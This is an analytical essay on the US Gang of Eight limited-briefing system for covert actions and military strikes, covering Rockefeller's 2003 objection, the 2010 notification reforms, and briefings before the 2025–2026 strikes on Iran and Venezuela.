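Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate intelligence committee in 1976, includes a procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection. Under section 8, the committee first votes on whether disclosure would serve the public interest. It must then consult the Senate's majority and minority leaders and notify the president, who has five days to object in writing (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If the president objects, the committee can bring the matter to the full Senate for another vote (Common Dreams, 2013).

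Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) found that the full Senate had apparently never voted under section 8, perhaps partly because the procedure is so elaborate. Rockefeller had a more basic problem, because section 8 covers information "in the possession of such committee" and he had heard about the program in an oral briefing at the White House. He would have had to tell the committee about the program before asking it to vote, and Republicans held the majority.

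Wider briefings might not have led the committee to use section 8. In 2013, after the press revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, some members of the committee said that secrecy had prevented them from warning the public. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) pointed out that section 8 would have let them try, but that the committee had never used it in nearly 40 years. Most members had supported the collection, so the dissenters would probably have lost a vote.

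A senator who cannot win a vote can still reveal a secret in a speech. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska tested this protection in June 1971. He called a night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and placed all 47 volumes in the public record. A federal grand jury then subpoenaed one of his aides.

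In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel for what he did at the meeting and his aide for helping with legislative work. The clause did not protect Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers, because this was not part of legislating. It also did not give an aide a general right to refuse questions about other people's crimes.

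So Rockefeller could have described the surveillance program on the Senate floor without going to prison, but he would have had no such protection if he had repeated it to a reporter. The Senate could still have punished him for the speech, since the Constitution allows each chamber to discipline its members and to expel them by a two-thirds vote. None of the members briefed on surveillance or interrogation revealed the programs in a floor speech. It is hard to blame Rockefeller for that, because if he had exposed the surveillance program and then learned that it was lawful and useful, he could not have made it secret again.

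### Rockefeller and the satellite

In December 2004, about 17 months after his letter to Cheney, Rockefeller openly opposed a different secret program. Without naming it, he told the Senate that a major intelligence purchase was "totally unjustified and very wasteful and dangerous to national security". The Congressional Record's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) shows that he, Carl Levin, Ron Wyden and Richard Durbin refused to sign the annual intelligence bill because it paid for the program. Rockefeller also warned that if the funding request came back the following year, he would probably ask for a secret session to debate the program and vote on ending it.

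Press reports soon identified the program as a stealth satellite, designed so that other countries could not detect it in orbit. The Senate intelligence committee had been raising concerns about it for four years and had voted unanimously to cancel it in each of the last two. Wyden could cite independent reviews and cheaper alternatives. He also invited other senators to visit the committee and "let our staff explain", an offer nobody could have made about the surveillance program. Security officials had approved Rockefeller's remarks in advance.

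Even so, Republican leaders considered disciplining Rockefeller and Wyden, according to *Fight Over Secret Satellite Program Is Revived* (Starks, 2007). The senators also failed to stop the program. The National Security Archive's *The Spy Satellite So Stealthy that the Senate Couldn't Kill It* (2004) explains that it survived because both chambers' appropriations committees and the House intelligence committee supported it. In June 2007 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, announced that he had killed a multibillion-dollar program, which he did not name. Several analysts believed it was the satellite, and one of them, Steven Aftergood, thought McConnell had made the decision on his own.

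Rockefeller fought the secret satellite program when he had staff, documents and a united committee behind him, which is some evidence that the briefing rules held him back on surveillance. But opposing surveillance was also much riskier politically, because his opponents could blame him for the next terrorist attack if he was wrong, whereas a mistake about the satellite would have meant losing some photographs.

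### How much was choice?

The briefing rules explain most of what Rockefeller failed to do in 2003. The stronger tools that Roberts had in mind required votes, and most of the people who could cast them did not know the program existed. Rockefeller was also unsure whether he should oppose it. He objected in writing and asked for help, which was the most obvious thing he could do alone. He could have followed up when Cheney did not answer, but a second letter probably would not have changed much.

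His inaction is harder to excuse after the White House meeting of March 2004. Once the eight leaders knew that the Justice Department objected, they had reason to suspect a legal problem even without advice from their own lawyers. Pelosi, Daschle and Rockefeller could have written to Bush together, asked to hear from the Justice Department or insisted on telling the full committees. As far as is known, they did none of these things as a group in the 21 months before the press revealed the program. They may have assumed that Bush had fixed the legal problem, but they could have asked whether he had.

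Members' own choices probably explain more of the silence on interrogation. They needed legal advice to know whether waterboarding was a crime, but not to judge whether the government should do it. Once Pelosi knew about waterboarding, she had as much access to Rice as when she complained about Iraq. Some members presumably said nothing because they approved, or because they feared another attack more than they disliked the methods.

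## What did the 2010 law change?

By 2009 Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, so members who had complained about the Bush administration's briefings could try to rewrite the rules. The House intelligence committee had nearly finished a bill to do this by June 24, when Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, told both intelligence committees in closed sessions that the CIA had kept a counterterrorism program from Congress since 2001. Panetta had learned of the program only the day before and had ended it. His disclosure gave the House committee another reason to change the rules.

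Journalists reported in July that the program was a plan to capture or kill al-Qaeda leaders with small teams, and that the CIA had never carried it out. They also reported that Cheney had told the agency not to inform Congress. Former officials replied that there had been too little to report. The law covers significant activities still in preparation, so their defense depends on how far the planning had gone.

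Even the eight leaders had apparently not been told, so this was exclusion rather than co-optation, and better rules for briefing them would not have prevented it. But the disclosure made it harder for the executive to ask Congress to trust the existing arrangements, which Pelosi's dispute with the CIA over waterboarding had already strained.

### The House committee's plan

The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2009), from the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, would have removed the Gang of Eight clause from the law. Each intelligence committee would instead write its own procedures for sensitive findings. A president could restrict a briefing only if the committee had decided, under those procedures, that some of its members did not need access. Explaining the bill, the House committee said the balance between the branches had "tipped towards the executive"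 over the previous eight years.

Other parts of the plan would have helped the members who were briefed. A member could have sent an objection to the director of national intelligence, who would have had 48 hours to report it in writing to the president and the member. The president would have had to give the committees the information they needed to judge whether an activity was lawful and worth its risks, including any "dissenting legal views" within the government. Within 30 days of a briefing, each committee would have received a record of which members of its chamber had attended. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CIA's inspector general would also have had to audit every covert action every three years.

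The committee's Republicans complained that the plan did not ensure bipartisan decisions about who would be briefed on what, and that the two branches could end up in constitutional gridlock. The first complaint was fair, because committees decide by majority vote and the majority party could in theory have written procedures that left the minority out.

Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, offered an alternative amendment. As the Congressional Research Service appears to describe it, a committee's chair and senior minority member would decide together whether to accept a president's request for a restricted briefing. If they disagreed, the president would get the restriction. One of the two normally belongs to the president's party, so the president would probably have got it most of the time. The committee rejected the amendment by 12 votes to 10, and then approved the bill with no Republican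 support.

### The veto threat

On July 8, 2009, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2009) warned that President Barack Obama's senior advisers would recommend a veto if the final bill contained the plan. It said the plan "undermines this fundamental compact between the Congress and the President" and described limited notification as an established way to protect the most sensitive operations. It also objected to giving Congress the executive's internal legal advice, which presidents of both parties had kept confidential.

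The second objection has some merit, because government lawyers might write less frankly if they expected legislators to read their disagreements. The appeal to tradition is weaker. The administration promised to limit briefings to the Gang of Eight only in extraordinary circumstances, but the committee was worried about what presidents could do under the law, and Obama's promise would not bind his successors.

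The House had planned to debate the bill the next day. According to *Digest for H.R. 2701*, the bill came off the schedule because of the veto threat. The Republican Study Committee (2010), a group of conservative House members, also blamed Pelosi's quarrel with the CIA.

### Would telling more members cause leaks?

In its veto threat, the administration mentioned the president's duty to protect sensitive information but gave no example of a legislator leaking any. The House committee's Republicans warned that a different provision of the same bill would "greatly and dangerously" increase the chance of disclosure. That provision would have given the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditors, access to intelligence.

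An incident from June 2002 is better evidence. In a closed session, Hayden told the two intelligence committees about two messages that the National Security Agency had intercepted on the day before the September 11 attacks. Shortly afterward, CNN reported the words of the messages. The FBI investigated, but prosecutors charged nobody. The timing made Congress an obvious suspect. But the committees' leaders had presumably heard about the messages too, so a smaller meeting might not have prevented the leak.

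The added risk also depends on how many people already know the secret. In 2009 the two committees had 37 members, including four leaders in the Gang of Eight, so briefing all the members would have added 33 legislators. Suppose everyone who knew a secret was equally likely to leak it. The surveillance program was first known to the eight leaders and about 90 cleared National Security Agency employees, so adding 33 people would have raised the risk by about a third. For a rescue mission known to only 20 officials, adding 33 people would have more than doubled the risk.

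Legislators may be more likely to leak than intelligence officers because they talk to reporters more often, though they usually know fewer operational details. Even so, the risk of leaks is a much better reason to restrict briefings on a small operation than on a program that employs hundreds of people.

### The compromise

The Senate committee's 2009 bill kept the Gang of Eight. When the executive withheld information from the full committees, it would have had to tell every member why and describe the covert action's main features. The bill would also have cut off funding for an intelligence activity unless the committees had been either fully informed or told that some members had not received all the information.

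Even Rockefeller, who had protested to Cheney, supported this approach and did not want to abolish limited briefings. According to the Congressional Research Service, he and Senator Olympia Snowe, a Republican, wrote that the eight-member procedure could serve "an important purpose for quick and timely notifications" on extraordinarily sensitive covert actions. The administration disliked the milder bill too, and Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, said he would recommend a veto.

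In March 2010 the White House named notification as one of three problems serious enough for a veto, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010). After three months of negotiation, the White House accepted a version that required more paperwork but dropped the description for other members and the limit on funding. The Senate committee said the changes "do not alter the fundamental compact" between the branches, using the same phrase as the veto threat.

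The Senate passed that version in August, but the House did not take it up. Pelosi then negotiated the addition of a review every 180 days and a general description for the members who had been left out. Senator Kit Bond, the committee's senior Republican, said in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010) that the description requirement was "somewhat weaker than our original language". Obama signed the bill on October 7 as Public Law 111-259, the first intelligence authorization act in nearly six years.

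### What the law requires

Most of the new rules are in section 3093 of the U.S. Code, which covers covert action.

| Subject | Before October 2010 | Since October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for limiting access | A statement, not necessarily written | A written statement |
| Later review | None | Every 180 days |
| Significant changes and undertakings | Notice, not necessarily written | Written notice |
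| Meaning of "significant undertaking" | Not defined | Six factors for the president to consider |
| Other committee members | No special notice | Notice that a limited briefing exists, and a general description |
| Legal basis | Not mentioned | Available to the committees on request |
| Record of who was told | Not required | The president must keep one, with dates |

The law also requires presidents to report ordinary findings to the full committees in writing.

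Within 180 days of giving reasons for a limited notification, the president must either open the finding to all members of both committees or explain in writing why it is still essential to limit access. Each new explanation starts another 180 days, and the law does not limit the number of renewals. The president applies the same test that justified the original restriction, without any outside check.

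The new explanation goes only to the eight, so most of the people with an interest in challenging the restriction never see the reasons for it. The Congressional Research Service said in 2013 that the explanation goes to all committee members, but the statute does not require this. Bond did not expect the review to cause the administration much difficulty, because officials often reconsidered such limits anyway.

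The review is still an improvement. A president who wants to keep a program from the committees for four years now has to approve that choice repeatedly, which leaves a series of documents that later investigators can compare with the facts.

The 2010 law requires the president to tell every member of an intelligence committee when a finding has gone only to the leaders, and to describe the finding in general terms. The same applies when only the leaders are notified of a significant change or undertaking. The law sets no deadline for either step. The description need only be "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing all members", so a good reason for secrecy can also justify a vague description.

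The two branches wanted different things from this clause. Feinstein (2010), in *Intelligence Authorization Act*, told the Senate that limited notification should protect certain sensitive details and was not meant "to shield entire intelligence programs" from the full committees. The same pages of the Congressional Record contain a letter from Robert Litt, general counsel to the director of national intelligence, who read the clause as allowing whatever description "the President deems appropriate". He asked the committee's leaders to confirm that they agreed. Obama (2010), in *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010*, repeated that he had enough flexibility to write a suitable description.

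Feinstein's reading fits the history of the clause, but Litt's fits its wording better. A president could probably satisfy the law by telling members only that a covert action concerned terrorism. Even that would matter, because members would know there was something to ask about.

If either committee asks for information about a covert action, the agencies must include its legal basis. Litt said this meant an explanation, not privileged advice or any particular document, and Obama agreed. Emptywheel's *Of Course the Intelligence Authorization Would Have a Signing Statement* suggested that an administration could name the statute it relied on, such as the 2001 authorization of military force, and withhold the Justice Department's opinions. A committee would then know which law the executive was citing, but not whether its legal argument was sound. The law also omitted the House plan's reference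 to dissenting legal views.

**Changes to an operation.** The executive must also give written notice of a significant change to a covert action, or of a significant new undertaking under an old finding. To decide whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider whether it:

- carries a significant risk of loss of life;
- expands existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations;
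- costs a significant amount of money or other resources;
- requires notice under the separate law on intelligence funding;
- creates a significant risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods; or
- could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations if it leaked.

Under the House plan, any one of a similar set of conditions would have automatically made an undertaking significant. The final law only requires the president to consider them. This is still useful because a president who approves a dangerous new step under an old finding can less easily argue that nothing important has changed.

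The 2010 law requires the president to keep a list of the members who received each finding or notice and the dates, along with the written reasons for limiting access. Unlike the House plan, it does not require the White House to give the list to the committees. The procedures the president and the committees adopt for carrying out the reporting rules must also be in writing. This gave the committees a chance to write the rules that the sponsors of the 1980 law had expected, but the committees did not seem to have done so by 2013.

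Another provision bears on Panetta's disclosure. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the head of every intelligence agency would have to certify each year that the agency had given the committees all the information the law required, or explain why it had not. Although this would not stop a determined official from hiding a program, it would give a director who signed the certificate a personal reason to find out whether anyone else was hiding one.

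### What would Rockefeller have gained?

If a president started the 2001 surveillance program again today, the main 2010 reforms would not apply, because the program was intelligence collection. The 180-day review, the notice to other members and the record of briefings cover only covert action. The reform's one change to section 3092 of the U.S. Code, which governs collection, lets the committees ask for an activity's legal basis, but they cannot ask about a program they have never heard of. The law also did not change the informal custom of Gang of Four briefings, so the executive could still brief four leaders that way.

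Suppose Bush had treated the program as covert action and followed the 2010 rules. If he had given his reasons for limiting briefings to the Gang of Eight when he first authorized the program in October 2001, the first review would have been due in early April 2002, and there would have been eight reviews before the press revealed the program in December 2005. He could have kept the restriction each time by giving a new statement. This would have been little extra work, since he was already renewing the program far more often.

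Rockefeller would have benefited mainly from having colleagues who knew they were missing something. Ron Wyden and Carl Levin, who later joined him in opposing the secret satellite, both sat on the Senate committee in 2003. They would have known that the White House had told only the leaders about a finding, and at least roughly what it concerned. They could have asked Rockefeller whether he was satisfied, or demanded that the White House brief everyone. He might have felt unable to answer, but he would no longer have been the only Democrat on the committee with a reason to press for wider access.

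He would also have had the administration's reasons for secrecy in writing. All eight leaders should have received written notice of any significant change Bush made to the program in March 2004. That notice would have told them something about how the dispute with the Justice Department had ended.

The 2010 law would not have given Rockefeller the independent advice he asked Cheney for in July 2003, because a briefed member still has no right to bring a lawyer, an engineer or anyone else. Under Litt's reading, he could not have insisted on seeing Yoo's opinion or the Justice Department's later doubts about it. The House plan would have helped more, because it covered dissenting legal views and would have sent his objection to the president within two days, with a written report back to him.

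The law would have made more difference to the CIA's interrogation program, which began under a covert action order. If Bush had considered the six factors honestly, he could hardly have decided that waterboarding did not require written notice to the eight leaders. The other committee members would have learned of the existence of a restricted program years before Hayden described the techniques to them in September 2006. As with surveillance, Bush could still have withheld the details by renewing his reasons for restricting access.

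### Which of the five conditions remain?

The law mainly weakens the executive's control over who is briefed. A president can still choose to brief only the Gang of Eight, but must now justify that choice in writing, reconsider it twice a year and tell the other members of the intelligence committees that they have been left out. These requirements make a restricted briefing more trouble, but none of them lets anyone overrule the president.

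The law also slightly eases the members' isolation. The eight no longer have to hide from their committees that a briefing took place, which makes the secret shallower in Pozen's terms, but the law doesn't explicitly permit them to discuss what they heard.

The 2010 law gives members little new help in judging a program. Written notices should be easier to study than a talk in the White House, at least if the executive lets members keep or reread them. The law clearly requires this only for the signed finding that goes to each committee's chair. It does not address taking notes or bringing staff, and it gives members no additional votes.

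The law could make it either harder or easier for the executive to meet the final condition, later using the briefing as proof of consent. An official list of names and dates should prevent mistakes like those in the CIA's 2009 chronology. But the list does not have to show what officials said or whether anyone objected. A president accused of acting in secret could use it to prove that senior members of both parties had known, while a member who disagreed would still need a copy of their own letter saying so.

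## How have presidents used limited briefings since 2010?

The 2010 law covers covert actions, and successful ones usually stay secret. So people outside the government cannot count how often presidents have limited a finding to the Gang of Eight since then, or say whether a 180-day review has ever opened one to the full committees. Most of the briefings that have become public concerned military attacks that the United States announced within hours, rather than covert actions.

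The CIA directed the May 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden and Navy SEALs carried it out, so it could count as a covert action, although President Barack Obama announced it that night. According to Abdalla's *Marco Rubio briefs senior members of Congress on Iran*, Obama briefed the Gang of Eight beforehand. Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid* (2026) describes briefings "on events leading up to" the raid, so the members may have known about the hunt without knowing the date.

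Either way, this was the sort of operation Congress had in mind in 1980, when it created the exception after the failed hostage rescue. It was short and dangerous, and a leak could have ruined it. Leaders of both parties had some chance to object, and nobody had to keep the secret for years. The operation is a reasonable standard for judging the notices of 2025 and 2026.

### Attacks are not covert actions

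President Donald Trump announced his attacks on Iran and Venezuela himself, so the covert action law did not apply to them. Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, told Jacobson (2026) that the Venezuela raid "simply cannot fit" the legal definition, since keeping a military plan confidential does not make it covert. Secret CIA work to prepare for an attack might still need a presidential finding.

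The War Powers Resolution of 1973, the main law on open attacks, requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report within 48 hours of doing so. It does not mention the Gang of Eight or define consultation, and Jacobson notes that courts have given little guidance on who may start military action. A president can therefore argue that calling a few leaders is enough.

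But such a call has none of the protections that the 2010 law added for covert actions, such as written reasons and later review. Officials can provide much less than the statute would require and still announce that they notified the Gang of Eight. The confusion is old, since the examples of proper limited notice that Speaker Jim Wright gave in 1987 were also military attacks.

### Who heard about the June 2025 strikes?

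On June 21, 2025, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. Early reports suggested that only Republican leaders had been told in advance. CNN later corrected its story, but Jacobson repeated the original claim as late as January 2026. Abdalla wrote that the administration had not notified the Gang of Eight at all. The table follows the corrected version, Ferris and Rimmer's *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*, except for Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford. Their entries rely on an earlier CNN report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats on intelligence committees not briefed before Trump ordered Iran strikes*.

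| Member | Post | When the member heard |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson (Republican) | Speaker | Before |
| John Thune (Republican) | Senate majority leader | Before |
| Tom Cotton (Republican) | Chair, Senate intelligence committee | Reportedly before |
| Rick Crawford (Republican) | Chair, House intelligence committee | Reportedly before |
| Chuck Schumer (Democrat) | Senate minority leader | Just under an hour before |
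| Hakeem Jeffries (Democrat) | House minority leader | After; officials had tried to reach him |
| Mark Warner (Democrat) | Vice chair, Senate intelligence committee | After |
| Jim Himes (Democrat) | Senior Democrat, House intelligence committee | After |

Schumer got the call at about 6 p.m. According to CNN's source, the caller said military action was imminent but did not name the country. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, first described such calls as a courtesy. Two days after the strikes, she said on television that Schumer "was briefed prior to the strikes" and that the White House had shown CNN the timestamps to prove it, as the Washington Examiner's *Karoline Leavitt says Hakeem Jeffries did not answer ‘courtesy’ call* reports.

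The timestamps show that somebody phoned Schumer, but not what he was told. If CNN's source is right, he did not know where the bombs would fall, so he could not have offered useful advice. The call let the White House answer a charge of partisanship, though a call like that can do almost nothing for Congress.

NewsNation's *White House says it tried reaching Dem leaders before Iran strike* notes that Leavitt's written statement did not mention Warner or Himes. Himes said he learned of the attack on Twitter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*. These two Democrats had the best access to intelligence on Iran's nuclear program. In a statement his office released that night, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on Trump’s Decision to Launch Direct Strikes* (2025), Warner accused Trump of disregarding "the consistent conclusions of the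 intelligence community". He would have been an obvious person to raise that objection before the strikes.

The attempts to reach Jeffries count against the idea that the White House planned to leave every Democrat uninformed. But if the report about Cotton and Crawford is correct, officials reached both Republican committee leaders and neither of their Democratic counterparts, which is harder to explain by bad luck than missing one Democrat would be.

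Partisan notice like this provides poor political cover because few of the president's opponents share responsibility for the decision. Johnson still tried to use it as cover, writing that "Leaders in Congress were aware of the urgency of this situation" and that the danger outweighed the time Congress would need to act. When the strikes began, three of the eight had not heard about them.

Fuller briefings were slow to follow. On June 24, Jeffries complained that the administration had canceled a House briefing and had not briefed the Gang of Eight "despite repeated requests" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration Canceling Congressional Briefing on Iran*, 2025). The administration held the first classified briefing, for senators, on June 26 and briefed the House the next day. By then, KRGV reported, news had emerged of a preliminary intelligence finding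 that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by only a few months. Trump had described the damage as far greater.

The administration also cut back the routine information it gave Congress. Legislators and their staffs briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, according to two people cited in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking. The reports stopped again after the Venezuela raid the following January.

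### Venezuela, January 2026

American forces bombed Caracas early on January 3, 2026, and captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. The administration had not told any of the eight beforehand. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, tried unsuccessfully to reach Warner after the raid had begun. The administration sent key members of Congress a short written notice late that morning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say*. Rubio briefed the full group on January 5.

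Rubio told reporters that this was "a trigger-based mission", meaning it would start when conditions were right, and that advance notice would have endangered it. Trump said he was worried about leaks from Congress. Both concerns were real, since soldiers flying into a defended city depend on surprise.

But Rubio's explanation is a better reason for withholding the timing than for withholding the plan. He said officials had prepared the operation for months, so they could have told the eight that a raid was under consideration without giving the date, which may be roughly what Obama did in 2011. The leaders could then have asked who would govern Venezuela afterwards, or on what legal basis the president could remove its leader.

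Lawmakers had in fact asked about an attack. In early November, Rubio told them at a classified briefing that the United States had no legal authority to invade Venezuela and oust Maduro, and that doing so would carry major risks, according to two people who attended. Hours later, the Senate narrowly rejected a resolution to block an attack. After the raid, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Rubio had "absolutely lied to Congress".

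Rubio answered that lawmakers had asked about an invasion, and "This was not that." He called the raid a law enforcement operation with military support, because Maduro was under indictment in the United States. That could answer Meeks, but it does not answer Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, who said he had asked whether the military buildup would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory and that Rubio had said no. There is no public transcript to check Smith's account against.

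If the accounts of the November briefing are right, it did more harm than silence would have, because it gave senators a reason to vote against the resolution. The Bush administration's 2005 briefings of selected Republicans were similarly meant to affect a bill on the treatment of prisoners. It is uncertain whether the November briefing changed any votes. Susan Collins, a Republican who had signaled that she might support the resolution but then opposed it, said after the raid that Congress "should have been informed about the operation earlier". Mike Lee, another Republican, publicly questioned the raid's constitutional basis, then said he was satisfied after a call from Rubio.

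Congress also seems to have known little about the military's related attacks on people it linked to drug cartels. Himes said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the administration was not briefing Congress on these attacks "in any meaningful way". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did brief lawmakers in December on strikes against suspected drug boats off Venezuela, after the campaign had started.

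### The complaint about Gabbard

In May 2025 an anonymous government employee filed a top-secret complaint about Gabbard. It accused her of withholding classified information for political reasons, and her office's lawyers of failing to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. According to Warner, the law gives officials 21 days to send such a complaint to Congress. The Gang of Eight did not see it until February 2, 2026, at least eight months after the employee filed it.

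*Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reported that, according to Gabbard's office, the complaint contained so many classified details that it needed a long legal and security review. The intelligence agencies' inspector general passed on another explanation from Gabbard, who said her acting general counsel had never told her that she still owed the employee security guidance on contacting Congress. The two explanations do not fit together well, because a careful legal review should have uncovered the missing step long before February.

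Officials hand-delivered heavily redacted copies to the eight. This was not a covert action either, and the whistleblower law that Warner and Himes cited concerns the full intelligence committees. The members asked for the intelligence report that had prompted the complaint. Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, a president's right to keep some internal advice confidential. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), Warner and Himes called this unprecedented for a report of that type and asked whether Trump himself had claimed the privilege.

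Republicans had already dismissed the complaint. Cotton said he agreed with an earlier inspector general that it did not appear credible, and Crawford called it an attempt to smear Gabbard. That inspector general had rejected the claim that Gabbard distributed intelligence along political lines, which gave Cotton some support, but had been "unable to assess" the allegation about her lawyers. The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, would not have treated the complaint as urgent but sent it to Congress out of respect for the earlier decision to do so.

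The committee chairs dismissed the complaint while the agencies were withholding the central document. Anyone who heard about the dismissal might assume the chairs had seen the evidence. Andrew Bakaj, the employee's lawyer, argued that nobody could fairly reach Cotton's conclusion from such a redacted copy. Bakaj was representing a client, but his objection seems right for the part of the complaint that the inspector general could not assess.

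Warner and Himes were much freer than Rockefeller had been. They knew which document was missing, and they could ask for it in a public letter and describe the refusal, but they could not make Gabbard hand it over.

### What the eight heard before the Iran war

Warner and Himes dated their letter February 24, 2026. That day, hours before Trump's State of the Union address, the eight met in a secure room in the Capitol for a briefing on Iran. Rubio and CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke to them by video from the White House, about two miles away, because security for the speech made the trip difficult.

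*How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the hour-long briefing for The New York Times from mostly anonymous interviews. Rubio and Ratcliffe covered the intelligence behind a possible attack, when it might happen and how Iran could avoid it by giving up nuclear enrichment. Rubio argued that Israel was determined to strike, and that Iran would hit American bases no matter who struck first, so the United States might as well join the attack. Some Democrats thought this argument was circular, because the American buildup was one of the things that might provoke Iran.

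This was more substantial notice than any of the eight had received before the attacks of 2025 or those on Venezuela, but it came very late. American and Israeli officials had discussed attacking the next day, then postponed the attack for a last round of talks in Geneva. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, complained in NOTUS's *Gang of Eight Tries to Gauge How Close Trump Is* that Trump had found time to move a large force into the region and so "has had the time to consult with Congress".

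Rubio never mentioned that the administration was considering regime change, according to people familiar with his comments. Six days earlier, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given Trump options that included a campaign to topple the Iranian government. Caine warned that such a campaign carried a high risk of American casualties and could destabilize the region. In the following days, more officials came to favor attacking Iran's leadership as well as its missiles and nuclear sites. On February 27, Trump ordered an attack that would begin with killing Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader.

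It is less clear that regime change was ever a settled aim. Ynetnews' *How Trump decided to strike Iran* summarizes a later New York Times report that Trump agreed with Israel about the strikes but rejected its scenarios for regime change, which American officials called "farcical". The administration's public statements also conflicted. Over the weekend, Trump spoke of devastating Iran's rulers so that its people could take over. On Monday, March 2, Hegseth said that this was "not a so-called regime change war" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

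So Rubio probably left out a serious option, not a final decision. The omission still mattered, because a member who thought the attack would be limited to missiles and nuclear sites would have been weighing a much smaller war than the one Caine had warned about. But Trump had said publicly that month that regime change "seems like that would be the best thing that could happen", so the eight had good reason to ask about it even if Rubio did not bring it up.

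Rubio telephoned the leaders again on Friday night, February 27, before the attack, and reached seven of them. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that he missed Himes. The armed services committees, whose members know far more about fighting a war, heard only after the bombing started.

### How the White House used the notice

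Critics said on February 28 that Trump had gone to war without approval from Congress. Leavitt replied that Rubio had called every member of the Gang of Eight "to provide congressional notification" and had reached seven, according to Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*. Johnson added that Rubio had briefed the group in detail earlier in the week, The Center Square reported.

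Neither statement answers the criticism, which was about permission. The eight cannot authorize a war on behalf of Congress, and nobody had asked them to. Fox News had correctly predicted this use of the briefing in its report on the February 24 session, saying that the White House was "locking in oversight consultation" and making it harder for critics to say they had been blindsided. That was a journalist's interpretation, not an official's admission.

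Rubio went further on March 2, saying that the administration had "complied with the law 100%" and had notified members within 48 hours, according to NOTUS's *Rapid U.S. Military Operation in Iran Hasn’t Sparked Quick Response by Congress*. "We just can't notify 535 people," he said. The 48-hour rule covers the report made after forces go into action and does not replace the duty to consult beforehand. Rubio also ignored the options between eight people and 535, such as telling the two intelligence committees.

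Johnson defended the secrecy by saying that the attack was defensive and that talking to Congress could have compromised security. This is a good reason to hide the hour of an attack and the location of Iran's leaders, but a poor reason to avoid debating the war itself. Trump had been threatening war openly for weeks while two aircraft carriers sailed toward Iran.

### Did the briefed members stay quiet?

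After the February 24 briefing, Schumer said "this is serious" and called on the administration to make its case to the American people. He did not elaborate. Warner also asked Trump to explain the country's goals. Thune told reporters that officials were "giving a lot of thought to the situation". For the next few days, the Democrats could hint that something was wrong but could not tell the public or most of their colleagues what they had heard.

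That restraint ended as soon as the bombing began. On February 28, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Statement of Sen. Warner on Military Action in Iran* (2026) questioned the war's legality and accused Trump of acting without an imminent threat. Himes used the briefings against the administration, saying that everything he had heard "before and after these strikes" confirmed that this was "a war of choice with no strategic endgame", according to OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026).

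The eight met officials again on March 2, along with the leaders of some other committees. Schumer called the answers "completely and totally insufficient". Jewish Insider (2026) reported that Johnson left convinced that Iran had posed an imminent threat, while Warner left unconvinced. Since both had heard the same presentation, party loyalty is a likelier explanation for their disagreement than anything the briefers withheld.

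The five conditions were therefore only partly present. The executive chose the audience, the members had no vote, and the White House later cited the notice in its defense. But the members had to keep the secret for four days instead of four years, so they had no long silence to explain later.

| Event | Officials' reason for limiting or delaying notice | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Bin Laden raid, 2011 | Presumably the safety of the raid | Useful notice |
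| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Urgency | Exclusion of three Democrats; token notice to a fourth |
| Venezuela raid, January 2026 | Risk to the mission; leaks | Exclusion, after misleading assurances |
| Gabbard complaint, February 2026 | Legal and security review; executive privilege | Exclusion, then partial notice |
| Iran war, February 2026 | Security; too many members to notify | Some useful notice, later cited as cover |

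The Iran notice seems to have helped the White House more with Republicans than with Democrats. Many Republican legislators told NOTUS that Trump had obeyed the law by notifying Congress before the attack, and most of them avoided taking a position on the war itself. Thune said that Trump had acted consistently with earlier presidents. A Republican who did not want to vote against Trump could cite the briefing as evidence that Congress had played its part, so the notice could be useful to the White House even if it did not silence Schumer or Warner.

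The public cases are also a skewed sample, because briefed members are free to speak about an announced war and have a strong political reason to do so. A member who has been privately uneasy about a covert action since 2022 would not appear in this record. The public dissent over Iran is therefore weak evidence that the 2010 law has solved the problem Rockefeller faced, especially since the law did not apply to the war.

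### After the 2026 election

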